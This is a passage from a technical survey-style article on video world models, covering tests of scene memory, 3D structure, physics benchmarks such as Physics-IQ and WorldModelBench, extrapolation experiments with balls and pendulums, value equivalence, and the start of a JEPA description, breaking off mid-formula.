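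Here $T$ is the last frame the model has seen, $\hat f$ is a generated frame, and $f$ is the engine's frame for the same moment.

A second test needs no reference video. The model generates video of movement along one of ten short paths and then back again, for example left for 24 frames and then right for 24. Each frame on the way back should match the frame from the same spot on the way out.

Ye and colleagues tested only two models, Matrix-Game 2.0 and their own MIND-World. They ran MIND-World with the recorded frames as context and also with only a starting image. Lower numbers are better.

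| Model | Recorded scene, first person | Recorded scene, third person | Retraced path, first person | Retraced path, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0, starting image only | 0.1188 | 0.1404 | 0.0306 | 0.0372 |
| MIND-World, starting image only | 0.1091 | 0.1066 | 0.0359 | 0.0327 |
| MIND-World, with recorded frames | 0.1035 | 0.1042 | 0.0309 | 0.0316 |

Ye and colleagues say that models with context memory outperform those without by more than 4%. For MIND-World, the gain is about 5% in first person but only about 2% in third person. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an error of 0.10 means that a typical pixel is wrong by almost a third of the range from black to white. The generated video matches the real scene poorly with or without the memory.

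The recorded frames may have helped so little because MIND-World's attention covers only 25 frames, about one second, so the model may have been unable to use most of the 50 seconds. Ye and colleagues conclude that current world models capture only short-term memory. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models, one of them a small baseline they trained on four processors.

A model that ignored the controls and showed the same picture throughout would get a perfect score for retraced paths, because every frame would match its counterpart. Matrix-Game has the best first-person score, even though it had no memory of the scene beyond its own output. But when Ye and colleagues told it to go left and then right, it stayed where it was instead of moving left, and ended up far to the right of its starting point. MIND-World did move left but didn't get back to where it started, so a poor match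 could mean either that it failed to retain the scene or that it was showing a different part of it.

MIND therefore can't separate memory from control, and the two interact. Giving MIND-World the recorded frames made its movements less accurate, and its first-person rotation error rose from 0.44 to 0.55. When the recorded character walked or turned at a different speed from those in the training data, the recording also made the predicted frames slightly worse.

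### Scenes made of geometry

Marble, the scene generator from World Labs, avoids most of these problems by generating the scene before anyone explores it. It stores the scene as Gaussian splats, a large collection of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs with fixed positions in space, which a program can draw from any angle. According to *World Labs Unveils New Model, Marble*, a finished world lasts indefinitely and does not change unexpectedly.

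However, the cup test began with the user putting the cup down, and splats alone don't handle that. Other software has to treat the cup as a separate object, move it, and record its new position. *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article from the time of Genie 2, made this point about an earlier World Labs system, whose 3D output left physics and game mechanics to external programs. Marble's collision mesh makes it easier to pass a scene to a physics engine, but the shape of a cup doesn't determine its weight, whether it holds coffee, or how easily it slides. Someone has to supply these properties before the engine can calculate what happens after a push.

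The geometry may also be wrong. World Labs warns that generated shapes can look correct but intersect themselves or have the wrong scale, which leads to nonsensical physics. If a model generates a whole kitchen at ten times its proper size, every picture of it looks the same as it would at the right size. But a cup that falls off the table drops 7.5 metres instead of 75 centimetres. The fall takes 1.2 seconds instead of 0.4, so the cup seems to fall in slow motion.

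World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that combines frame generation with geometry. The company's earlier real-time model, RTFM, generated each frame from previous frames and had no explicit geometry, as Rubloff notes in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*. Atlas attaches a camera position to every image in its context, so the images are organized by location. It can output new views, depth maps, and complete scenes made of splats. World Labs released Atlas on 12 November, according to the company's *Research & Insights*.

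Atlas is good at recovering the shape of a real place. On seven benchmarks for predicting the 3D position of each pixel, its average relative error was 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialized models. But it invents whatever the input doesn't show, so a scene can persist and still be wrong in those parts. From one photograph of a garden, it reproduced the garden accurately in an aerial view and made up the buildings around it. With two more photographs, it got the whole scene right.

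The evidence for Atlas is weakest on change over time. With footage from three to five cameras, it can freeze a moment and show it from a new angle, but the footage already contains the event. World Labs also says that Atlas "aids in building" simulations in which a robot handles rigid, jointed or soft objects. The announcement's benchmarks cover only camera control and reconstruction, so they don't measure how well Atlas predicts what an object will do next.

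### Histories that lead to the same place

Consistent pictures are only indirect evidence of a state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with a finite number of states. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A model with the right state therefore has to treat histories as equivalent when they lead to the same situation and distinguish them when they don't.

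Vafa and colleagues work with moves that are either legal or illegal. For a world with chance events and camera frames, the corresponding condition would be

$$h_1 \sim h_2 \iff p(o_{\text{future}} \mid h_1, do(a)) = p(o_{\text{future}} \mid h_2, do(a)) \;\text{ for every action sequence } a.$$

If one user puts a cup straight on a table and another puts it on a shelf first and then moves it to the table, the model should make the same predictions for both from then on, as long as everything else is the same. A third user hides the cup in a drawer. All three then turn to the wall and see identical frames, but the model has to distinguish the third user's history from the other two because that user will see an empty table when they turn back.

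The wall example also shows that a model can predict the next frame well without having the right state. As long as all three users face the wall, a model that has kept no record of the cup makes perfect predictions. It makes an error only when they turn, which may be one frame in several hundred. Vafa and colleagues make a similar point with a version of Connect Four. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, even though it has no information about the board.

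The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were trained on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and then the turns in between. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise, and a third on random wandering. All three did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every next turn they proposed was legal, and a small network could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity more than 90% of the time.

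The new test gave a very different result. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed for the same destination. The model trained on shortest routes passed about one time in ten, and the one trained on random wandering passed about half the time. The random-wandering model was also nearly perfect at telling different situations apart, while the others were poor at that too. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the shortest-route model's output, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others.

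Forcing the shortest-route model to take a detour at 1% of its turns cut its success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds. The model trained on random wandering handled detours much better. Its training data contained many odd routes to the same corner, which favored learning where the corner was. This fits the results on robot actions, where training on commands that no expert would give also made the models more accurate.

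The taxi result doesn't show that Genie 3 lacks a state. The models were small, their world was a grid of symbols, and a video model that sees the street has information that a list of turns doesn't provide. Exact merging is a high standard, which a useful approximate model might fail. But a video model, too, can do very well at each step, and even contain a readable estimate of where it is, without treating equivalent histories alike. The retraced paths in MIND test a small part of this, because leaving and coming back should lead to the same state as staying put. They don't test separation, so a model that shows the same table after every history could still pass.

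### Depth and motion inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a *probe*, a small network trained to read some quantity, such as depth, from that activity while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, the model contains information about that quantity in a fairly accessible form.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a range of video models in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* Their probes estimated depth, the 3D positions of points and camera movement. Probes on the best video generators did very well, in some cases better than large models built specifically for 3D tasks, although the generators had not trained on 3D data. The probes did learn from 3D data, which accounts for part of their performance. But the same type of probe did worse on other models, so the generators' representations also made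 a difference.

Some of this knowledge seems to come from training on video rather than images. In *From Image to Video* (2025), Vélez, Polanía and colleagues compared versions of the same architecture trained to generate images or videos. The video version had better representations for estimating depth and tracking points, as one would expect if a network learns about distance from how things shift when the camera moves.

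The closest evidence on motion and identity comes from *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025). Nam, Son and colleagues found that certain layers of video generators match a point in one frame with the same point in another. Without extra training, these matches tracked points through real videos better than existing self-supervised models did. Steering generation based on this finding also made the videos more consistent, which suggests that the generators use the matches to produce video.

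An older experiment showed more directly that an image generator uses depth. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) found a simple representation of depth in Stable Diffusion, the family of image models GameNGen was built from. When they changed this representation during generation, the layout of the picture changed to match.

Together, these studies are good evidence that video models represent some 3D structure. World Labs makes the narrower claim that they lack an *explicit* understanding of it, and a user still can't get an object's coordinates from Genie 3. But an agent's policy could in principle use information spread across a network's activity just as well as a list of coordinates. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did something similar with M's memory.

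The evidence for a lasting state is much weaker. The probes read depth and motion from frames that the network was processing at that moment, so they show only that it represents what is in view. Most of the models were also ordinary video generators, which can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. An action-controllable model that works frame by frame can't do this. A successful probe also doesn't guarantee that a model will pass the merging test, since a probe found the taxi's intersection more than nine times out of ten in a model that failed it.

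To settle the case of the cup, a researcher would have to apply the probe while the user is facing the wall. If the probe still recovered the cup's position, the researcher would then change the position encoded in the model and check whether the cup has moved when the user turns back.

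## How much physics video models have learned

A model that keeps track of the cup while the user faces the wall could still wrongly predict what happens when the cup rolls off the table. Someone who says a video model has learned physics may mean any of three things about that fall.

A claim that a video model has learned physics may only mean that its videos look plausible. For example, a dropped cup speeds up as it falls and breaks on the floor, and viewers notice nothing wrong. Human viewers or a vision-language model can judge this.

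The claim may also be that the model predicts the particular outcome. A cup that leaves a 75 cm table at half a metre per second lands about 0.4 seconds later, 20 cm from the edge. A video in which it lands 40 cm away can look natural, so testing this claim requires comparing the video with film of the real event, or measuring the cup's motion in the video and comparing it with a calculation.

Or the model may have learned the law behind the fall. Its predictions should then stay correct for heights and speeds missing from its training data. The cup should land twice as far from the edge if the table is four times as high. Only unfamiliar cases can test this, because a model could get the familiar ones right by imitating similar clips. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it on unseen cases, whatever form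 the law takes inside the model.

### Judging by eye

*WorldModelBench* (2025) mostly tests plausibility. Its physics score gives one point for each of five conditions: objects don't start moving without a force, solids don't deform oddly, liquids flow naturally, objects don't pass through each other, and nothing floats. *WorldModelBench* also collected 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 generators and used them to train an automatic judge with two billion parameters, which predicted violations with 9.9% lower error than GPT-4o. The paper reports that training a generator to score higher with this judge improved the generator's results.

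The cup that lands 40 cm from the table would get all five points. As with WorldExam, a high score therefore proves much less than a low one.

Some of the physics in a generated video can also come from the prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if the prompt mentions a falling apple, the apple may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

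Judges make mistakes too. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5, the model that scored reactions in WorldExam, correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in a video but only 64.6% of those about physics. Human ratings are not a very reliable standard either. When Gao and colleagues had annotators rate videos of the same experiment for physical correctness, two annotators' ratings put a pair of videos in the same order only 56.6% of the time.

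Clear violations of physics are easier for people to spot. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from research on infants, contrasting possible events with impossible ones. In its impossible computer-generated scenes, objects vanish, change their properties, jump from place to place or pass through each other. People told possible from impossible events almost perfectly, while most models performed at chance, 50%. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* lists newer models' scores on the test alongside human scores.

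IntPhys 2 tests whether a model can recognize impossible events, but a model that can't might still seldom generate them. *LikePhys* (2025) adapts the idea to video generators. It pairs simulated videos that differ in one violation, such as a ball that bounces too high, and checks whether the generator assigns the valid version a higher likelihood. This removes both the prompt and the human judge. But it still tests only whether a model rates possible events as more likely than impossible ones, and many wrong predictions are possible events.

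### Filming the same experiment twice

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested prediction in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They set up 66 small experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and ran each one twice, filming from three angles. This gave 396 eight-second videos. In their benchmark, Physics-IQ, a model receives either the first three seconds of a video or just the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a description of the scene, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

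A program then marks the pixels where something moves in the real video ($M_{\text{real}}$) and in the generated one ($M_{\text{gen}}$), and measures how far the two areas overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

One version of this measure covers only where things move, another also covers when they move, and a third also covers how much they move. A fourth measure compares pixel values. Dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice, so even two real takes overlap by only 0.678 on the most lenient version. The final score is scaled so that a second real take would get 100.

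Of the eight models tested in January 2025, a version of VideoPoet that received several frames scored highest, with 29.5. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8, the best of the models that received one frame, and Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, little better than guessing.

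Motamed and colleagues concluded that visual realism is unrelated to physical understanding, but eight models are too few to show that. Sora also lost points because it often cut to another shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which is not a physics error. Still, its results show that a model can generate realistic video and predict badly.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark. They found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected both problems, changed the scoring so that every video counts equally, and tested six newer generators from a single frame.

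| Model | Original benchmark | Verified version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

On the original benchmark, the best single-frame result from these tests is 35.4, compared with 22.8 in early 2025. The highest score that Rädsch and colleagues knew of was 62.6, but that system used a latent predictor to guide a video generator, so the score wasn't due to the generator alone.

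Sora 2's results show that such scores can be poor measures of physics. With the same prompts, it scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. Better prompts doubled the April score to 25.3 on the original scale, mostly by reducing unwanted camera movement. A moving camera changes nearly every pixel, so a model can lose most of its points for camera movement even when the dominoes in its video fall correctly.

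### Forty experiments without a reference film

Gao and colleagues avoid the reference film by testing relationships that hold at any scale. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at 45° rises to exactly a quarter of the distance it covers before it returns to its starting height. A program can check this in pixels, without knowing the ball's speed or the strength of gravity. In most of the 40 tasks, an error $e$ earns a score of

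$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a},$$

where $a$ is the error that earns half marks. Physics counts for 85% of the total. The other 15% is for visual consistency, and a video that fails the consistency check gets no points for physics. A total of exactly 15 therefore means a perfectly coherent video with no correct physics in it.

Gao and colleagues tested eight generators with four videos per task. The table shows results on some of the tasks for the two best models and for Wan 2.2, which comes up again below.

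| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 97.01 | 98.16 | 93.09 |
| Charged spheres pushing apart | 98.34 | 97.24 | 15.00 |
| Reflection of light | 96.15 | 49.82 | 0.00 |
| Pendulum with a large swing | 57.76 | 79.88 | 53.77 |
| Free fall | 29.50 | 25.84 | 22.72 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.37 | 26.06 | 14.79 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
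| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.76 | 54.89 | 35.66 |

All eight models did well with connected vessels, which only requires knowing that the water ends up level. They did poorly on free fall, with an average total score of only 26.61, because the distance the ball falls has to grow with the square of the time. The ball stayed visible and moved coherently enough to pass the consistency check in every video, so the models could produce plausible motion without predicting the fall correctly.

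The measuring program probably didn't cause the low scores, since it gave an average of 97.53 to animations that Gao and colleagues computed from the correct equations. But those animations were much cleaner than generated video. Seedance's 57.76 is an average of partial marks, not the percentage of its videos that were right, and it depends on how strict Gao and colleagues made each task.

### Tasks nobody trained Veo 3 to do

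Three of the researchers behind Physics-IQ also helped write the best-known paper for the other side, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The whole team works at Google DeepMind, which makes Veo 3, the model the paper covers. The paper reports that Veo 3 can do a wide range of tasks without explicit training for them ("zero-shot"), including outlining objects, detecting edges, editing images, and solving simple mazes and symmetry puzzles. It also reports that the model shows some grasp of physical properties, what objects are good for and how to use tools.

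Wiedemer and colleagues see a parallel with language models, which acquired general abilities from the simple task of predicting text. The parallel supports the argument that predicting video well requires knowledge of the world. A model probably could not do all this by copying whole clips, since few clips in its training data are likely to show, for example, a photograph gradually turning into an outline of its edges. Other researchers have since tried the same approach in medicine. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes a study in which video generators outlined organs in CT scans and forecast later phases of a 3D scan.

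But edge detection requires no physics, and mazes require very little. For tasks that do involve physics, a model's success rate matters because an agent that relies on a prediction usually can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. Newer benchmarks make that rate easier to check. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), for example, has 436 cases, each with a starting picture, an action or instruction, and several questions with known answers about what the video should show.

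The results from Gao and colleagues suggest that video models can get physics right without special training, but not consistently. Seedance scored 96.15 for the reflection of light, and Wan scored zero. The ability to generate good video does not seem to guarantee that a model will get reflection right.

### Balls outside the training range

None of these tests can establish that a model has learned a physical law, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which videos the models trained on. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on simulated videos. The experiment is now two years old and the models were small, but it is still the clearest test of whether models learn physical laws by predicting video.

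The simulated world was two-dimensional and had three kinds of event. A ball rolls at constant speed, two balls collide without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways falls in an arc. Kang and colleagues generated up to three million videos of each and trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters. A model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast each ball is moving, and generated the rest. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and calculated the average error in their velocity:

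$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t \in T} \left| v_t^i - \hat v_t^i \right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of frames in which they are fully visible, and $v$ and $\hat v$ are the velocities in the generated video and in the simulator.

For new videos with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the models were almost perfect. When trained on the most data, the 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.012 for the rolling ball, close to the measuring program's own error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large.

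More data and bigger models reduced the error inside the training range but not outside it. For a medium-sized model, the error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. A rolling ball only has to keep moving at the same speed, so these models had not learned even the law of inertia.

Scale did help with new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulator, Kang and colleagues built scenes in which a red ball and four other types of object fall and collide. The four were chosen from eight types, such as bars, jars and other balls, which gives 70 possible combinations, and ten of these were used only for testing. People judged 67% of the largest model's videos physically abnormal when it had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the figure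 was 24%.

Small gaps in the training data also did little harm. In the collision test, Kang and colleagues left out whole blocks of speed combinations, and the model still predicted well if training examples surrounded the missing block. The large errors came from combinations beyond the edge of the data, so the models could interpolate but not extrapolate.

To find out what the models did instead of following a law, Kang and colleagues trained one only on fast balls, with speeds from 2.5 to 4, and tested it on slower ones. The generated balls sped up towards the training range. They trained a second model on the same videos plus mirror images, which showed balls moving in the opposite direction. This model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Kang and colleagues infer that the model imitates the most similar training case. That is probably broadly right, but a ball moving right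 at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left, so the match must also depend on something else, perhaps the ball's position.

They also tested which features matter most in this matching. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given a few frames of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square in all 1,400 test cases, so colour took priority over shape. Tests of other pairs of features ranked colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape. These results are weaker evidence against video models than they seem, because every blue object in the training data was a square and nothing indicated that a blue ball was possible. A model trained on millions of ordinary videos would have seen many objects of the same shape in different colours.

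### Pendulums after pretraining

Kang and colleagues avoided pretraining so they could control what their models had seen. But nearly all the models that people call world models are pretrained, and a test that Li and colleagues published in November 2026 suggests that pretraining changes the result.

Researchers further trained six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Given the first frame and the ceiling's movement, a model has to generate 12 seconds of the lamp swinging. The researchers used the standard training objective for such generators, with no term for physics. The extra training was necessary because none of the six had previously produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

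Li and colleagues then tested for three effects, each harder to learn than the one before. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's own natural rhythm. It should stay on a circle, because its rod is rigid. And wide swings should take slightly longer than narrow ones:

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n \left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \dots \right)$$

$T_n$ is the time for a very small swing and $\theta_0$ is the largest angle in radians. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing. This effect was hard to learn from the training videos, where the nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement.

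All six models reproduced the first effect. Five reproduced all three, provided they first received two seconds of a real swing. Simply copying the rhythm of those two seconds can't explain this, because the effect shrank only a little when Li and colleagues replaced the real swing with an artificial one whose timing didn't depend on the angle.

The result most relevant to Kang's experiment concerns the lamp's length, which sets its rhythm. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For test lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, a model that copied the nearest training case would be wrong by 14–17%. The adapted version of Wan 2.2 had a median error of at most 6.3%, and its lamps swung at a rhythm outside the training range in all 36 tests.

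Li and colleagues also trained two models on the same videos without a pretrained generator. These models had about half Wan's error on the familiar kind of video, but they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of the 36 tests. They had trained only on scenes with one lamp, and when given a scene with three, they merged the lamps into one. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate.

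This roughly reproduces Kang's finding for models trained from scratch, but the result for pretrained models is the opposite. None of the generators could swing a lamp before the extra training, so pretraining did not teach them the law. It seems to have taught them to represent scenes as separate objects with their own lengths, which let them apply what they learned in the extra training to new cases. Wan even got the rhythm right for a lamp in a real photograph.

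The reversal has limits, since Li and colleagues went only about 15% beyond the training lengths, whereas Kang and colleagues tested speeds as low as 1 after training on 2.5 and above. Nobody has reported running Kang's harder test on a large pretrained model. The lamps also move smoothly, and collisions seem to be a separate problem. Li and colleagues also trained Wan on a rocking block, which should lose speed each time it hits the floor, but the generated block lost only 31% as much speed as the real one. Collisions are also among the worst tasks for the generators that Gao and colleagues tested.

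Pretraining does not guarantee that a model learns physics. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) reports on a fine-tuned version of Cosmos, another pretrained generator. When the researchers removed the ground from a scene, objects often stayed in the air. When they added more objects, the objects merged before touching. The researchers' own model, which represents scenes explicitly in 3D, handled both changes. The comparison used an older version of Cosmos and comes from the developers of a rival system, but a model that had learned why objects rest on the ground would have shown them falling.

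### Orbits without Newton

A model can predict very well without having learned the law that produces what it predicts. Kepler's ellipses gave good predictions of the planets' positions decades before Newton explained them, but unlike Newton's law, they don't help predict the path of a thrown ball.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up by Vafa and others to the study of taxi routes, tested this on a sequence model trained on the orbits of planets. The test is called an inductive bias probe. Limited data always leave several ways to continue a pattern, and the way a model continues it shows what the model has learned. The researchers fit the trained model to many small artificial datasets in which the right answer depended only on the state of the system, then looked at how it filled in the cases the datasets left out. As in the taxi test, histories that lead to the same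 state should get the same answer.

The model predicted orbits well, but it did not apply Newton's mechanics when the researchers adapted it to a new task, and the force law it implied was not Newton's.

Video generators may still have learned such a law, even though the orbit model did not. The orbit model was trained only on orbits, so a rule specific to orbits was enough. A video generator is trained on footage of thrown balls, waterfalls and people on swings, so a shared representation of gravity would be much more useful to it. But it has to infer positions from pixels, whereas the orbit model was given exact positions.

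As in the orbit experiment, good prediction is still only weak evidence that a video model has learned a physical law. The test by Li and colleagues doesn't fully avoid this problem, because they trained and tested their models on the same kind of motion. A closer equivalent of the orbit experiment would be to train a model on pendulums under unusually weak gravity, then check whether it also makes a dropped ball fall more slowly.

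Scores reported by Gao and colleagues hint that current video generators have not learned a single, general rule for gravity. Seedance scored 82.60 on a test of whether small swings of different widths take the same time, but only 29.50 on free fall, although gravity governs both. The tests have different tolerances, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap would be surprising in a model that had learned a general rule.

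### People fail these tests too

One reply is that this standard is too strict, since people's intuitive physics also fails in unfamiliar cases. For example, many adults expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. Kang and colleagues say that a person who has learned a physical law can easily extrapolate it, but they concede that scientists took centuries to work out Newton's laws of motion.

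This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a failure to extrapolate proves a model has no physical knowledge. But it doesn't address the other failures, which are mistakes people don't make. Nobody expects a blue ball to turn into a square, and people had almost no trouble with the impossible events in IntPhys 2. The comparison with people is also irrelevant if the model is meant to be a simulator, because engineers don't use people's guesses as simulations either.

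### Accurate where it matters

A better reply is that a simulator needs to be accurate only within its range of use. This fits the point that the accuracy a model needs depends on the decisions at stake. Yu and colleagues add that no model of limited size could be accurate everywhere.

Kang's own results support this reply, since the models' errors within the training range were barely larger than the measurement error. Ordinary physics engines also have a limited range, and one that treats every object as rigid will mispredict how a sponge behaves.

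A learned model can predict motion more accurately than the correct equation when nobody knows the right numbers to put into the equation. Li and colleagues compared Wan with the pendulum equation of motion for a swinging lamp. With the lamp's true length, the equation's average error was 11.5 mm, lower than Wan's. With a wrong length, the equation's error rose to 175 to 214 mm, while Wan's error with the same wrong length stayed at 38 to 39 mm because Wan estimated the length from the picture.

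It is hard to know where a video model's reliable range ends. The range depends on the speeds, sizes, colours, camera angles and many other features of its training data, and the model's output contains no warning when a case falls outside it. A physics engine's assumptions, by contrast, are in its code, so an engineer can see that it treats sponges as rigid. Wang and colleagues list the lack of any formal guarantee that world models obey physical law as one of the main gaps between them and traditional simulators.

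HunyuanVideo, one of the six generators in the lamp experiment, was second only to Wan in predicting the lamp's path, and its pictures were closer to the real ones than Wan's. But when Li and colleagues gave it a single frame of a lamp released from 60°, the lamp stayed at that angle in mid-air.

Developers can find a model's limits by testing it when its use is narrow. If a robot will only push a dozen kinds of cup across one table, developers can push those cups at many speeds and compare the results with the model's predictions. Nobody can test Genie 3 this way, because its users can ask for any scene they can describe.

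## Whether a world model has to predict pixels

In the lamp experiment, the model that predicted the motion best did not produce the most accurate pictures. LeCun thinks world models should predict an abstract representation instead of pictures. If he is right, action-controllable video models are the wrong kind of model, even if they respond well to actions.

### Leaves beside the road

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives LeCun's usual example of a driver, who has to anticipate what other cars will do but doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

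The leaves are both unpredictable and irrelevant. These properties often go together, but not always. Whether a child will run into the road is hard to predict but matters a great deal, and the pattern of a brick wall is irrelevant even though it is easy to predict.

Early video predictors produced blurry images where detail was unpredictable. Researchers trained them to minimize the squared difference between predicted and real pixels, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures. If a leaf may swing left or right, that average shows a faint leaf in both places. LeCun still lists this blurring among his reasons for giving up pixel prediction.

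Diffusion models avoid the blur because they sample one possible future instead of averaging them all. A questioner raised this with LeCun at a February 2026 workshop at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (aadimnepal, 2026), LeCun replied that a powerful enough random input makes it easy to produce sharp pictures but doesn't guarantee that the model represents the underlying structure of the world. That is true, but no training method guarantees such a representation, and probes have found information about depth and motion inside several video generators.

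The notes also draw a comparison with science, where the ideal gas law relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking some 10²³ molecules. But physicists had to discover that pressure and temperature were the right quantities, and a learned model likewise has to discover which quantities to use.

### A ball in front of a hedge

Irrelevant detail is a problem even when a model can predict it, because pixel error weights every pixel equally. Suppose a robot has to catch a ball in front of a hedge. Each frame has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The ball covers 100 of them and is 0.5 brighter than the hedge.

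Model A draws every leaf perfectly but puts the ball in the wrong place. That makes 200 pixels wrong by 0.5: 100 where the ball is missing and 100 where it shouldn't be. Model B puts the ball in the right place but gets each of the 9,900 leaf pixels wrong by 0.1. Their mean squared errors are

$$\text{A: } \frac{200 \times 0.5^2}{10{,}000} = 0.0050 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{9{,}900 \times 0.1^2}{10{,}000} = 0.0099$$

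Model A has about half the error of model B, but a robot that relies on model A will miss the ball. A model that drew the hedge perfectly and left out the ball would have an even lower error, 0.0025, because it would be wrong only where the ball should be. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder similarly reproduced bricks in detail but missed the road tiles. Engineers could give the ball's pixels more weight, but they would have to know in advance that the ball matters.

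### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines precisely what it means for a model to get everything relevant right. Many planning methods use a value function $v$, which scores how good each state is. They improve $v$ through repeated Bellman updates, which set a state's value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

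Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if they give the same Bellman updates for all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim \tilde p}\big[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big] \quad \text{for all } s,\; \pi \in \Pi,\; v \in \mathcal V$$

The first model has transition probabilities $p$ and rewards $r$, and the second has $\tilde p$ and $\tilde r$. On each side, the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the model supplies the reward and the next state $s'$, and $v$ scores that state. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

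In the ball example, let $v$ be 1 if the ball ends up within the robot's reach and 0 if it doesn't. Assume there is no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the ball has an 80% chance of ending up within reach, the correct update is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that gets this chance right gives 0.72 whatever it predicts about the leaves, but one that always puts the ball out of reach gives 0, even if it predicts the leaves perfectly.

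Grimm and colleagues also prove a general version of the point about pixel error. If a model is too small to represent everything, fitting it as closely as possible to the recorded transitions can result in a model that isn't value equivalent to the real environment, even when another of the same size would be.

What a model can ignore therefore depends on its use. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relax this requirement by using only functions that are the true values of some policy. Many models can then qualify even for all policies at once, and planning with any of them gives an optimal policy. Such a model can predict anything about features that don't affect the reward, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues argue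 that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns approximately this way.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the reward first. A model that leaves out the hedge because its only task is catching balls would not help a robot trim it.

### How joint-embedding prediction works

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, needs no reward. It also predicts no pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version from Meta that learns from ordinary video in five steps:

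1. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, called representations or embeddings.
3. A predictor receives these representations and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the representations of the missing blocks.
4. A second encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the representations that the predictor should have produced.
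5. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

In slightly simplified notation, training minimizes

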